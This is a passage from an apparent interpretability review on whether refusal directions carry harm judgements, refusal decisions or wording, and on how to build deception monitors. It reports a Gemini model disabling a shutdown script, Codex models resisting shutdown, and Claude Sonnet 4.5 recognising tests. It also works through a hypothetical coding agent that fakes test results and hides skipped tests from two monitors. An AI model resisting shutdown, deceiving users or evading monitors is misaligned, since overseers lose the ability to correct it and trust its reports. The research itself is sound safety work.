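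The model's preference for the right name is the difference between the scores it gives the two names before turning them into probabilities. Ablating a single feature reduced this preference by 0.67 on average, from a starting value of about 3.7, and hardly affected prompts with other answers. But after Munigety ablated fifteen of these features at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts, so the features contribute to the answer without being necessary for it.

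When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features still responded to the right names, but the average effect of ablating these features fell by more than half. A feature can therefore still reliably indicate what is in the input after it has become a poor point of control.

Munigety counts a feature as a "finding" once an intervention on it shifts behaviour in the predicted direction. Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard and would call such a feature a control handle. The wording state in the invented model would easily meet Munigety's standard.

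Some claims fail before anyone tests them with an intervention. In September 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that they had withdrawn a result about model internals. They were studying requests with some letters replaced by look-alike characters. One of their models refused 99% of such requests, whether harmful or harmless, and they wanted to know whether the substitution had destroyed the model's representation of harm or left it intact but unused.

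They fitted a harm direction on the plain versions of the requests and applied it to the disguised versions. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models they tested, but because the same requests appeared in both sets, its score could partly reflect features of individual requests instead of harm. When they left the tested requests out of the fitting, the score fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

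So the result failed as an association, and Zhang and colleagues withdrew it for that reason. They separately describe the checks behind their probes as correlational and say settling the question about harm would take a causal experiment they have not run. Applying Pearl's levels would have revealed the missing intervention but not the mistake that invalidated the result.

### Rerunning the model

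Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual evidence the ideal but "exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice". It is that difficult to obtain for patients, but much easier for language models.

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: infer the background factors behind what happened, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with the background factors held fixed. The first step is the hard part when the question is about someone's headache, because nobody knows everything about their body that day. For a language model, the background factors are the prompt, the weights and any random numbers used to pick tokens, and researchers can record all of them. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore treats a network as a causal model with no hidden randomness, so that a given input and intervention always produce the same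 output. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) also maps simple networks onto deterministic causal models, and carries out Pearl's three steps by running the unchanged network on a changed input.

Joshi and colleagues object that ordinary patching performs only the middle step, because it lacks a structural model of how the variables depend on one another. But the network *is* such a model, since its weights determine how every activation follows from earlier ones. To find out whether a model would have refused a particular prompt without some component, researchers can remove the component and run the prompt again. In the example with 100 prompts, comparing the two runs of each prompt would show which responses switched. For claims about activations, then, counterfactual evidence requires little more than a second run. Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this, because they list as an open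 question when patching amounts to a counterfactual.

Proponents of this view are right that researchers must say what they hold fixed. In the invented model, removing the judgement prevents the refusal unless researchers hold the decision on, and both counterfactuals are true of the same prompt. But what to hold fixed is a choice about which experiment to run, and researchers can run either one.

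Reproducing a run exactly also takes care. Zhang and colleagues set their models to always pick the most likely token, yet only 12–58% of replies were identical when they repeated a run, and 1.0–4.3% of the verdicts on whether the model had refused changed. Different batches of prompts made the hardware add numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences that resulted sometimes changed which token the model picked. Researchers who want to know what would have happened on one prompt should therefore keep the batch the same, or repeat the unaltered run to see how much it varies.

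Rerunning the model doesn't help when the claim is about a concept. To learn whether the model would have refused if it *had not judged the request harmful*, researchers need to know which change in the activations removes that judgement and nothing else. If they ablate a direction that carries the decision to refuse, they get an accurate counterfactual about the decision instead of the judgement. In the stronger half of their argument, Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, an identification gap that can remain even when the evidence is at the right level.

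Rerunning also covers only the prompts that researchers try. Joshi and colleagues press this point against those who would judge interpretability purely by success on practical tasks, since success on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. Asiaee's remedy is to state in advance which population of prompts and interventions a score describes. If the tests are a random sample from that population and each score lies between 0 and 1, the number of tests $n$ needed to estimate the average to within $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, is at most

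$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this gives 738 tests. With 100 prompts, as in each of the main tests by Arditi and colleagues, the guaranteed margin is about 14 points. That is enough to show that ablation removes most refusals, but the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of request missing from the sample.

### The order of the stages

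Even perfect evidence at all three levels wouldn't show which state is the decision to refuse. In the invented model, moving from association to counterfactual evidence rules out the vocabulary state but doesn't distinguish between the judgement, the decision and the wording.

Pearl's levels classify questions by the evidence they need, while the distinction between prerequisite, substrate and downstream effect concerns a state's place relative to a target. The rest of Pearl's framework does represent order, because its causal graphs have arrows and separate a direct effect from one that passes through an intermediate variable. In a language model, researchers know much of the order in advance from the sequence of layers. But a graph whose nodes are layers and attention heads doesn't show which node is the decision. To identify that node, researchers have to define the decision and say how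 it would differ from the judgement before it and the wording after it.

Causal abstraction, one of the tests that Joshi and colleagues recommend for steering, can include this information. Researchers write down a simple causal model, match its variables to parts of the network, and check that swapping a variable between two runs has the effect the causal model predicts. If its only variable is "refusal", which switches the apology on or off, then the parts of the network that carry the judgement, the decision and the wording would all match it. A causal model with three variables in sequence also predicts which swaps should change the language model's answers about whether the request is harmful and whether it will help.

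## The views that do without a claim of identity

Joshi and colleagues want stronger evidence before anyone says that a direction *is* a model's refusal mechanism. Other researchers question whether the field needs such claims. Pragmatists would judge a "deception feature" by how much it helps with a task that matters, such as catching lies. Another group holds that "deception" describes what a whole system does, so it may not correspond to any single feature.

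### Success on a task that matters

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his team explain why they stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now start from a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as detecting deception in future systems. Since nobody can study those systems yet, the team picks a proxy task for today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

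The best argument for this approach comes from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers compared autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity, and found designs that scored better. A perfect reconstruction would have been very informative, but the researchers couldn't tell what a somewhat smaller error would let anyone do with the autoencoder that they couldn't do before.

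The team learned more from testing autoencoders on tasks. It had expected probes built on a few autoencoder entries to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this mostly turned out to be false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were good at finding things nobody had been looking for, such as entries that are active when a model knows facts about the person or place in a prompt. The reconstruction scores had shown none of this, and the team cut back its work on autoencoders.

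Pragmatists are also free to ignore a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems, knowing that it would be shut down before it had finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The Google DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They never had to decide whether some direction "is" self-preservation. (The explanation may not cover every model, since other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.)

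*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar standard for the whole field. Orgad, Barez and colleagues would evaluate interpretability by how far its findings enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research, though they don't want to discourage exploratory work.

The question of identity is harder to avoid in the Google DeepMind team's main example. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. The Google team counts this as a success that needed very little understanding of the model. In a footnote, however, it says the direction might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case the steering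 itself could have caused the bad behaviour. The team doubts that this happened but says it is important to check. The rate would rise under either explanation, so researchers need to know what the direction represents before they can tell whether the tests had been hiding misalignment.

Joshi and colleagues generalize this worry into a reply. They argue that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if the proxy has picked out structure that matters beyond its own prompts. They see this as a question of identifiability and cite the failure of autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data as an example. The Google DeepMind team uses the same failure to show that tasks reveal problems that internal scores miss. Both are right, since a task did expose the problem, but only because someone ran it on data that differed from the training data.

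The pragmatists know about this danger, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's open problems as "the proxy fidelity problem". The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to test on different data. This is good advice, but researchers still have to work out which data to use.

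### Two monitors with the same score

The distinction between prerequisites and downstream effects can help developers choose what to monitor. Suppose they want an alarm that goes off when a coding agent deceives its user about software tests. The target is the agent's decision to deceive. One monitor reads a state that records whether the agent skipped the tests. That state is a prerequisite in the cases the developers have in mind, because the agent decides to deceive when it has skipped the tests. Another monitor reads a state that is active while the agent makes up results, which is a downstream effect of the decision.

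The developers try both monitors on 200 transcripts. In half of them, the agent ran the tests and reported the results. In the other half, it skipped the tests and made up results. Both monitors classify all 200 transcripts correctly, so on this proxy task there is no reason to prefer either. The developers then use them on 1,000 new replies:

| What the agent does | Replies | Deceptive? | Skipped-tests monitor | Made-up-results monitor |
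|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests and reports the results | 800 | No | Silent | Silent |
| Skips the tests and makes up results | 20 | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| Skips the tests and says so | 100 | No | Alarm | Silent |
| Skips the tests and changes the subject, so the user assumes they passed | 20 | Yes | Alarm | Silent |
| Runs the tests but makes up a failure, following a hidden instruction to delay the release | 10 | Yes | Silent | Alarm |
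| Runs the tests and also makes up sample results at the user's request | 50 | No | Silent | Alarm |

The skipped-tests monitor catches 40 of the 50 deceptive replies and misses deception that has a different cause. It also raises 100 false alarms, in cases where the agent had a reason to deceive but was honest. The made-up-results monitor catches 30 of the 50 and misses deception that takes a different form. It raises 50 false alarms, in cases where the agent invents results for an innocent reason.

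These differences affect what the developers should do next. If they train the agent to admit when it has skipped tests, the first monitor will raise more false alarms even though the agent has improved. If the agent learns to leave things out rather than make things up, the second monitor will miss more deceptive replies. An alarm that goes off when either monitor does would catch all 50 deceptive replies but raise 150 false alarms. Requiring both monitors to go off would remove the false alarms but catch only 20 of the 50.

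A pragmatist can reply that the developers should have put all six situations in their test set, which would have exposed the difference without any theory about what the states are. But the developers first have to think of the situations, by asking what could activate each state without the decision and what could lead to the decision without activating the state. They can skip this reasoning if they can collect a large, representative sample of real use with reliable labels, which they can't do for deception by future models. The Google DeepMind team itself says it would be reasonable to put off studying lie detection until researchers have better examples of naturally occurring deception.

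### Deception as a description of a whole system

Smith, Angelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, raise a doubt that would remain even with a perfect test set. They distinguish two levels of description. An *intentional* description attributes mental states such as beliefs and desires to a system, as when someone says that a chess program wants to protect its queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. An *algorithmic* description explains how the system carries out a task. Directions, features and circuits belong to this level, which comes from the neuroscientist David Marr.

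They argue that strategic deception belongs to the intentional level because it requires acting on beliefs about what other agents think and how they will react. A model trained to say in every situation that the sky is green would say something false, but it wouldn't be strategically deceptive, because its answer wouldn't depend on any beliefs about the listener.

A deception detector that reads a model's internals needs some link between the two levels. The most convenient link is what Smith and colleagues call a simple correspondence, in which one algorithmic variable matches one intentional state. Their example is the refusal direction: if it works as advertised, reading it can replace the statement that the model has decided to refuse. They describe several ways in which deception could be less convenient:

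- It might consist of simpler intentional states, which consist of simpler ones in turn, with simple correspondences only at the bottom.
- A model might implement it in several overlapping ways, for instance with different algorithms for different phrasings of a question.
- It might emerge from the whole computation without matching any part of it. A chess program that searches through possible moves can "know" that one move is better than another, yet this knowledge lies in the search as a whole, and there is no single variable from which to read it.

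In the last case, looking for the deception feature could be a category mistake. Smith and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organised, so there is no further building to find.

This possibility could also undermine the distinction between prerequisite, substrate and downstream effect. The invented model with the bomb request had a decision state only because the example assumed one. If a real model deceives in the way the chess program prefers a move, researchers could find many prerequisites and downstream effects, but no substrate smaller than the whole process. Every smaller candidate would fail the tests for a substrate, even in better experiments.

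Neuroscience gives this doubt some support. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, report that efforts to explain thought by mapping the brain in fine detail had disappointing results, partly because brain circuits rarely match cognitive functions one to one. They see a similar problem in language models. Researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but finding where a fact was didn't mean they could edit it effectively there.

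### The objection from refusal

A commenter on the post objected that the argument went too far. The commenter argued that refusal shows at least some intentional states have useful internal counterparts, and that researchers can make progress on those without a general theory. The commenter added that even a state with no compact description has an algorithm behind it. In the worst case that algorithm is the entire network, but narrowing it down to half the network would be an improvement.

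Smith and colleagues largely agreed. They accept that simple correspondences may exist for some states, and they don't think anyone has to complete a general theory first. They reject the assumption that something like the refusal direction must exist for every state of interest. They still think it is a mistake to look for the part of a model that implements a state when only the whole model does. The reader replied, fairly, that the post's wording suggested a stronger claim, since its title refers to a problem to solve *before* building a detector.

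The answer is convincing within its limits, but both sides treat the refusal case as settled. If the direction encodes the recognition of harm, it corresponds to a different intentional state from the decision to refuse.

The reader also suggested a way around the problem. If a model's belief in a fact does have a simple correspondence, researchers could catch every case in which the model believes one thing and says another. If lying in this sense includes all strategic deception, a lie detector would be enough. A co-author of the post doubted both steps. A model may store "Paris is in France" in a way that researchers can look up, but it may have no such entry for "this safeguard is adequate". And someone can deceive without lying, by saying whatever the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability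 Needs Philosophy*, add that people also deceive through actions, such as a feint in sport, or by leaving something out, as the agent did when it skipped its tests and changed the subject.

Smith and colleagues propose breaking strategic deception down into the abilities it requires: a model of the world, a model of itself, a model of the user, the pursuit of long-term goals, and hidden reasoning. These may be easier to find than deception itself. But they are prerequisites, so a monitor built on them would have the same weakness as the skipped-tests monitor. A model may track what a user believes in order to mislead them, or just to explain something clearly.

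In an important concession to the pragmatic view, the same author allowed that a supervised probe for one kind of bad behaviour might not need a solution to the problem of levels and might well count as a deception detector. But someone still has to label the training examples, usually by behaviour, whereas lying depends on what the speaker believes. One could define deception by behaviour alone, for instance as persistently giving answers that users misinterpret. But Williams and colleagues point out that the hope of detecting deception from a model's internals relies on a definition in which the model's internal states matter.

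### Criteria for representation

Philosophers have suggested a middle course, which is to keep claims about what a state represents but say exactly what would make them true. People in machine learning often call any internal activation a "representation". *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses the word more strictly, so that what a model represents can explain its behaviour. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. To check this explanation, the researcher needs to know what it means for a model to represent a word as a verb, and to do so incorrectly.

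Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. A pattern misrepresents when it leads the rest of the system to treat an input as having a property that the input lacks.

The first criterion is very weak. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, who adopts nearly the same one, measures the information that a state $R$ carries about a feature $z$ as

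$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

where the entropy $H$ is the average surprise at learning the value of $R$, and the second term is the surprise that remains once $z$ is known. Any value above zero is enough. In the invented model, if bomb and soup requests are equally common, all four states carry one bit of information about harm, including the vocabulary state. The criterion of use rules out the vocabulary state but, like ablation, doesn't separate the other three.

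The possibility of error separates the two states more clearly. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and the model classifies this as a request about violence. The judgement state is then on when it should be off, and the rest of the model treats a harmless request as harmful, so the state misrepresents harm. Now suppose the cooking assistant declines to write a poem. The decision state is on with nothing harmful present, but this isn't an error about harm, because the model never treated the poem as harmful. So the decision state doesn't represent harm, even though it carried a full bit of information about harm in the first two prompts.

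Yetman rejects the criterion of error. A map of Toronto that gets everything but the highways wrong still works for someone who only uses highways, and a driver who consistently reads an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost. Success and failure therefore depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. That is true, but Harding only requires that error be *possible*, and the highway map is itself a representation that is mostly wrong.

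Yetman's other disagreement with Harding is more useful for judging monitors. Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman requires a state to support robust behaviour across the range of tasks where the feature matters. A real map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other. By the same standard, a state that represents harm should guide the model when someone asks whether a request is harmful or asks for a safer version of it, as well as when the model decides whether to refuse.

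A state could meet all of Harding's criteria for representing deception without being an intention to deceive anyone. For instance, it could represent that a character in a story is lying. Yetman restricts the account to states meant to fit the world, such as beliefs, and leaves out states meant to change it, such as intentions. Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire, and they consider it an open question whether and how AI systems make this distinction internally. A judgement of harm is like a belief, so researchers can test it by looking for mistakes, but a decision to refuse or an intention to deceive can't be mistaken in that way.

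## Whether the refusal direction carries the judgement of harm, the decision or the wording

Chat models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Researchers can use these cases to work out what a refusal direction carries, because the harmfulness of the request does not match the model's response.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied such cases in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last formatting token of the prompt. Refusal directions usually come from the second position. The model has processed the whole request by both positions, so a difference between them reflects what it computes over the few formatting tokens in between.

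At each position, Zhao and colleagues formed two reference groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which group the exceptions resembled more:

| Exception | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, model answers | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, model refuses | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

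Activations at the end of the instruction vary with what the user asked for, while those at the end of the prompt vary with what the model is about to do. The first result is also some evidence that the activations don't just reflect surface cues such as alarming words. Models often refuse harmless requests that contain such words, and if the activations reflected only the words, the activations for these requests would have resembled those for harmful ones. The second result doesn't separate the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal, since the two normally occur together.

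With jailbroken prompts, activations at the end of the prompt generally resembled those of accepted requests, but for some kinds of jailbreak, activations at the end of the instruction still resembled those of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a monitor that uses the activations at the earlier position. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

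The same drop in refusals can also require different repairs depending on the cause, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out. If a model still recognises harm but doesn't act on it, developers need to fix the connection between recognising harm and refusing. If it has stopped recognising the harm, it needs more or better safety data.

### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two are nearly at right angles. But adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the models refuse. In the invented model, adding the judgement, the decision or the wording also always produced a refusal.

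To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues needed an outcome other than refusal. They put each request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They call this the reply-inversion task because the correct answer to a harmful request is affirmative, whereas a model would normally decline the request.

Each of the three roles predicts different answers when researchers add a direction:

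| What the added direction carries | Cake request (normally "No") | Bomb request (normally "Certainly") |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of harm | "Certainly" | "Certainly" |
| Decision to refuse | "No", or the model declines to answer | "Certainly", or the model declines to answer |
| Wording of refusals | "No" | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake request changed the answer to "Certainly", and reversing it on the bomb request changed the answer to "No". This is good evidence that the direction carries a judgement of harm. It can't simply be promoting the vocabulary of refusals, because it leads to an apology in one task and to "Certainly" in the other. The direction is a prerequisite for the decision to refuse.

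Adding the refusal direction left the model's answer about the cake at "No", and Zhao and colleagues conclude that its judgement hadn't changed. But in the examples in their slides, adding the refusal direction also changes the answer about the bomb request from "Certainly" to "No". If "No" reflected the model's judgement, the direction would have made it judge bomb-making harmless. A simpler explanation is that the direction promotes words like "No" whatever the question is. The "No" about the cake would then be weak evidence of the model's judgement, because the model would have given that answer whether or not its judgement had changed.

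A reader of the post version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that the "refusal rate" in this task was just the rate of answering "No", and that answering a question with "No" isn't refusing to answer it. Jiachen Zhao, the paper's first author, replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description and that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting refusal tokens. That would make it a downstream effect that carries the wording of the refusal.

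The direction could still carry the decision, though. A model that has decided to decline, but is allowed to say only "Certainly" or "No", might choose "No" as the closest thing to declining. When the reader asked what would happen without the fixed answers, Zhao expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer something like "No".

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a check that avoids this ambiguity, in models that write out their reasoning before answering. In a classification task, steering against a "compliant" direction made the models write "I cannot assist", while steering against a perceived-harmfulness direction made them write "it is safe". "I cannot assist" doesn't classify the request as harmful or safe, so the two directions clearly had different effects. However, that phrase could still come from a decision to decline or from a direction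 that just produces stock phrases.

Later work has adopted the method of using two token positions. *HARC* (2026) computes both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the position, and contrasts recognition of harm with the model's "commitment to refuse". The reply-inversion task does not support a claim as strong as commitment. The direction computed at the later position can also still capture harmfulness, because any information about the request's harm that the model represents there is part of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

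### Particular harms that raise the refusal direction

If the refusal direction comes after a judgement of harm, activating that judgement at an earlier layer should increase the projection onto the direction. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) tested this in Gemma 2 2B in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. They took the refusal direction from layer 15, calculated which changes at layer 5 would most increase the projection onto it, and looked for sparse autoencoder features that matched those changes.

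The experiment used three harmless prompts that the model was close to refusing. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, the entries included some labelled "scam" and "fake". For a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, they included "infectious disease". Adding one of these entries to the prompt tokens made the model refuse, and its stated reason usually matched the entry. With "scam" added, it said it would not explain how to scam people, and with "infectious disease" added, it mentioned a potentially dangerous pathogen.

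Adding the refusal direction also made the model decline the payment question, but the first reason it gave was that asking for money for a service is "a legitimate business practice". One would expect this if the scam entry changes how the model interprets the request and the refusal direction acts at a later stage.

However, a model's stated reasons for refusing are weak evidence because, as a commenter noted, models seem to decide to refuse, write "I'm sorry", and only then produce a justification. The contrast was also less clear for the bacterium, where adding the refusal direction led the model to warn that bacteria are extremely dangerous. The calculation at layer 5 is better evidence that these entries feed into the direction, because it doesn't depend on the model's stated reasons. It covers only three hand-written prompts in one small model, though.

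Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions could differ between categories of risk in the models they studied, while refusal directions were more consistent. This is consistent with several different judgements contributing to one later state, which could be the decision or a standard form of words.

### Harm and moral judgement in OLMo-3

Recognising that a request is harmful is different from judging that an action is morally wrong, and refusals could depend on either. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined which of the two affects the refusal direction. The main tests used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer, Ai2, also publishes versions from earlier stages of training.

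The experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests. In a typical pair, one request is for help embezzling an employer's funds and the other is for help managing them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between the two runs and measured the result at the last position before the reply, along a refusal direction and along a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

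Some patches copied only moral content, which Reblitz-Richardson had identified by comparing morally loaded texts with neutral ones. The smallest copied a single direction of this content and the largest copied 16, with each patch containing all the directions in the one before. For a patch with $k$ directions, the transfer is

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change in the reading with } k \text{ moral directions patched}}{\text{change in the reading with everything patched}}$$

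| Moral directions patched | Transfer to the refusal reading | Transfer to the moral judgement reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Patching along more moral directions kept changing the moral judgement reading, but the refusal reading stopped changing after three. Patching along a single *harm* direction gave a transfer of 0.33 to the refusal reading, more than patching along all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on the harm the model recognises and only a little on its wider moral knowledge.

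The levelling-off appeared in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later, but the evidence for a gap between refusal and moral judgement is weaker. The confidence interval for the overall difference ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving this would take about 140 pairs. The harm direction also explains only about a third of the effect on the refusal reading.

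The test suggests that recognition of harm comes before the refusal direction in OLMo-3 and contributes to it. The test can't show whether the direction carries the decision or the wording, because it measured only the reading along the direction, not what the model wrote.

### What OLMo-3 does without the direction

When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, OLMo-3's refusal rate on a set of borderline and harmful requests fell from 0.25 to 0.00, but its accuracy on moral judgements hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). In the invented model, removing the judgement changes the answer about harm, but removing the decision or the wording does not. So the refusal direction seems to come after the judgement.

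The control questions asked for moral judgements about scenarios, but the judgement that leads to a refusal is whether a request is harmful. By Reblitz-Richardson's own account, moral judgement in OLMo-3 draws on much more than harm, so it might survive even if the model could no longer recognise harm. The reply-inversion question would have been a better control.

Reblitz-Richardson computed the harmful-minus-harmless contrast in the base model, before any chat training, and found that its cosine with the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155. The base model had not been trained to refuse, so its contrast should mostly reflect the content of the requests. If the refusal direction were simply recognition of harm carried over from the base model, the two should be more alike. Chat training does rotate existing representations, but the directions for moral content still had a cosine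 of 0.757 with their base-model versions. The much lower cosine for refusal therefore suggests that chat training created a largely new direction.

When Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction from the output of just one layer, OLMo-3's refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model began refusing 33 requests that it had answered before and stopped refusing 17 others. Removing any of five random directions changed none of its responses. This may be because ablation, as with Khemais's three carriers, removes a distinction between requests without favouring compliance.

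The 17 replies that no longer counted as refusals all followed the pattern "Certainly, however" and redirected the user. The model opened its replies differently but still steered away from the request, which looks more like an effect on wording than on the decision.

### Disagreement between model families

Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. Removing its refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 0.900 to 0.475 and accuracy on 48 moral scenarios from 0.75 to 0.604 (seven more wrong answers). Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747. Ablating the refusal direction at half strength reduced accuracy by 0.083 but left the refusal rate at 0.90. In this model, the direction seems to carry part of what the model uses to make moral judgements. If those judgements also lead to refusals, the direction is at least partly a prerequisite.

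The interchange test supports the same conclusion. At layer 12 of Llama, the transfer from patching moral content was 0.85 to the refusal reading and 0.79 to the moral judgement reading, so there was no sign that refusal used only a narrow part of that content. But OLMo-3's transfer to refusal was higher at layer 12 (0.43) than at layer 16 (0.24), where Reblitz-Richardson ran the main test, so some of the apparent difference between the models comes from comparing different layers.

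Llama also shows signs of a decision forming before layer 16. When Reblitz-Richardson patched out harmful content at layers 8, 12 or 14, the refusal reading fell. Doing so at layer 16 had no clear effect, although adding harmful content still raised the reading. We would expect this pattern from a decision state, because removing the reason for refusing shouldn't undo a decision the model has already made. The pattern could also come from a prepared wording that no longer depends on the harm that prompted it. In OLMo-3, removing harmful content still lowered the reading at layer 16.

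Qwen2.5-7B falls between the two. Its refusal reading responded to more than the single harm direction (0.54 against 0.38), but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether it used moral content as broadly as moral judgement did. Removing the refusal direction took refusals from 1.000 to 0.000. Accuracy on the moral scenarios fell from 0.875 to 0.812, which is within the range that random directions produced.

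GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, may not have a single refusal direction. None of the candidate directions removed more than 4% of its refusals while leaving the text coherent. Its decision to refuse can also form after both positions that Zhao and colleagues studied. The model refused all seven harmless requests tested when Reblitz-Richardson inserted into its reasoning an argument that the request was harmful.

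Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the reply-inversion test with a harm direction. Adding it flipped 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. A follow-up matched the steering strength and used a random direction for comparison. This time the harm direction flipped none of Llama's answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. This doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues' result for Llama 3, since the directions and the steering differed, but it leaves no good evidence that a separate direction controls Llama-3.1-8B's judgement of harm.

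### Persona as a possible prerequisite

A model's persona might also affect whether it refuses. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that steering towards a compliant persona nearly eliminated refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. Projecting out the persona direction two layers after adding it raised the refusal rate to 75.7%, while projecting out a random direction left it at 32.3%. The persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona direction isn't just the refusal direction reversed.

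The paper's title and conclusion use "refusal" for different stages. The title puts refusal after persona, but the paper concludes that persona acts after the model has computed refusal and before the model expresses it. If so, persona is a prerequisite for the visible refusal but not for the decision to refuse, which the model has already made.

The evidence for this order comes only from models steered towards the persona, so the order may not apply to ordinary refusals. Part of the evidence is also hard to interpret. When the researchers tried to restore refusals in Llama by adding the refusal direction at layer 14, Llama Guard 3 classified 98.1% of the replies as unsafe, but the replies averaged only 0.01 when another model scored their harmful detail from 0 to 3. The steered model was no longer refusing, but it doesn't seem to have been usefully complying either. The paper warns that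 adding refusal early may cause a separate kind of failure.

The names are also open to question. To find the compliant persona, the researchers contrasted eight instructions to answer fully with eight instructions to be evasive, withhold information or refuse. This is close to a contrast between deciding to answer and deciding not to, and harmfulness varies less in it than in a comparison of harmful and harmless requests. The "refusal" direction, as noted earlier, could carry recognition of harm. The results are therefore consistent with both the original labels and a reading in which a decision to answer overrides recognised harm, with no persona involved.

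### Refusing people who disclose suicidal thoughts

In the invented model, the cooking assistant declined to write a poem for a reason other than harm, which helped to separate the decision to refuse from the judgement of harm. A study of replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts comes close to a real version of this test. These people usually want support, not help with something harmful, but some models still decline to engage.

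Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, computed refusal directions from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. They then used the directions to take readings on social media posts from three datasets. The readings distinguished posts a model refused to engage with from posts it engaged with, scoring 0.73–0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88–0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the direction sharply reduced these refusals, while removing a random direction had little effect.

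The same direction therefore contributes to refusals of both harmful requests and people in distress. This counts against the idea that the direction carries a judgement that the *request* is harmful, unless the models mistake disclosures for harmful requests. Goel and colleagues say their results don't establish whether the models make this mistake. The reply-inversion question could also help test this.

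Their data are also useful for separating the decision from the wording, because they recorded several ways of not engaging. Besides refusing explicitly, a model could refer the person elsewhere in place of responding, or give a generic reply that ignored what the person had said. Subtracting explicit refusals from all refusals gives the share of these other replies, before and after removing the direction:

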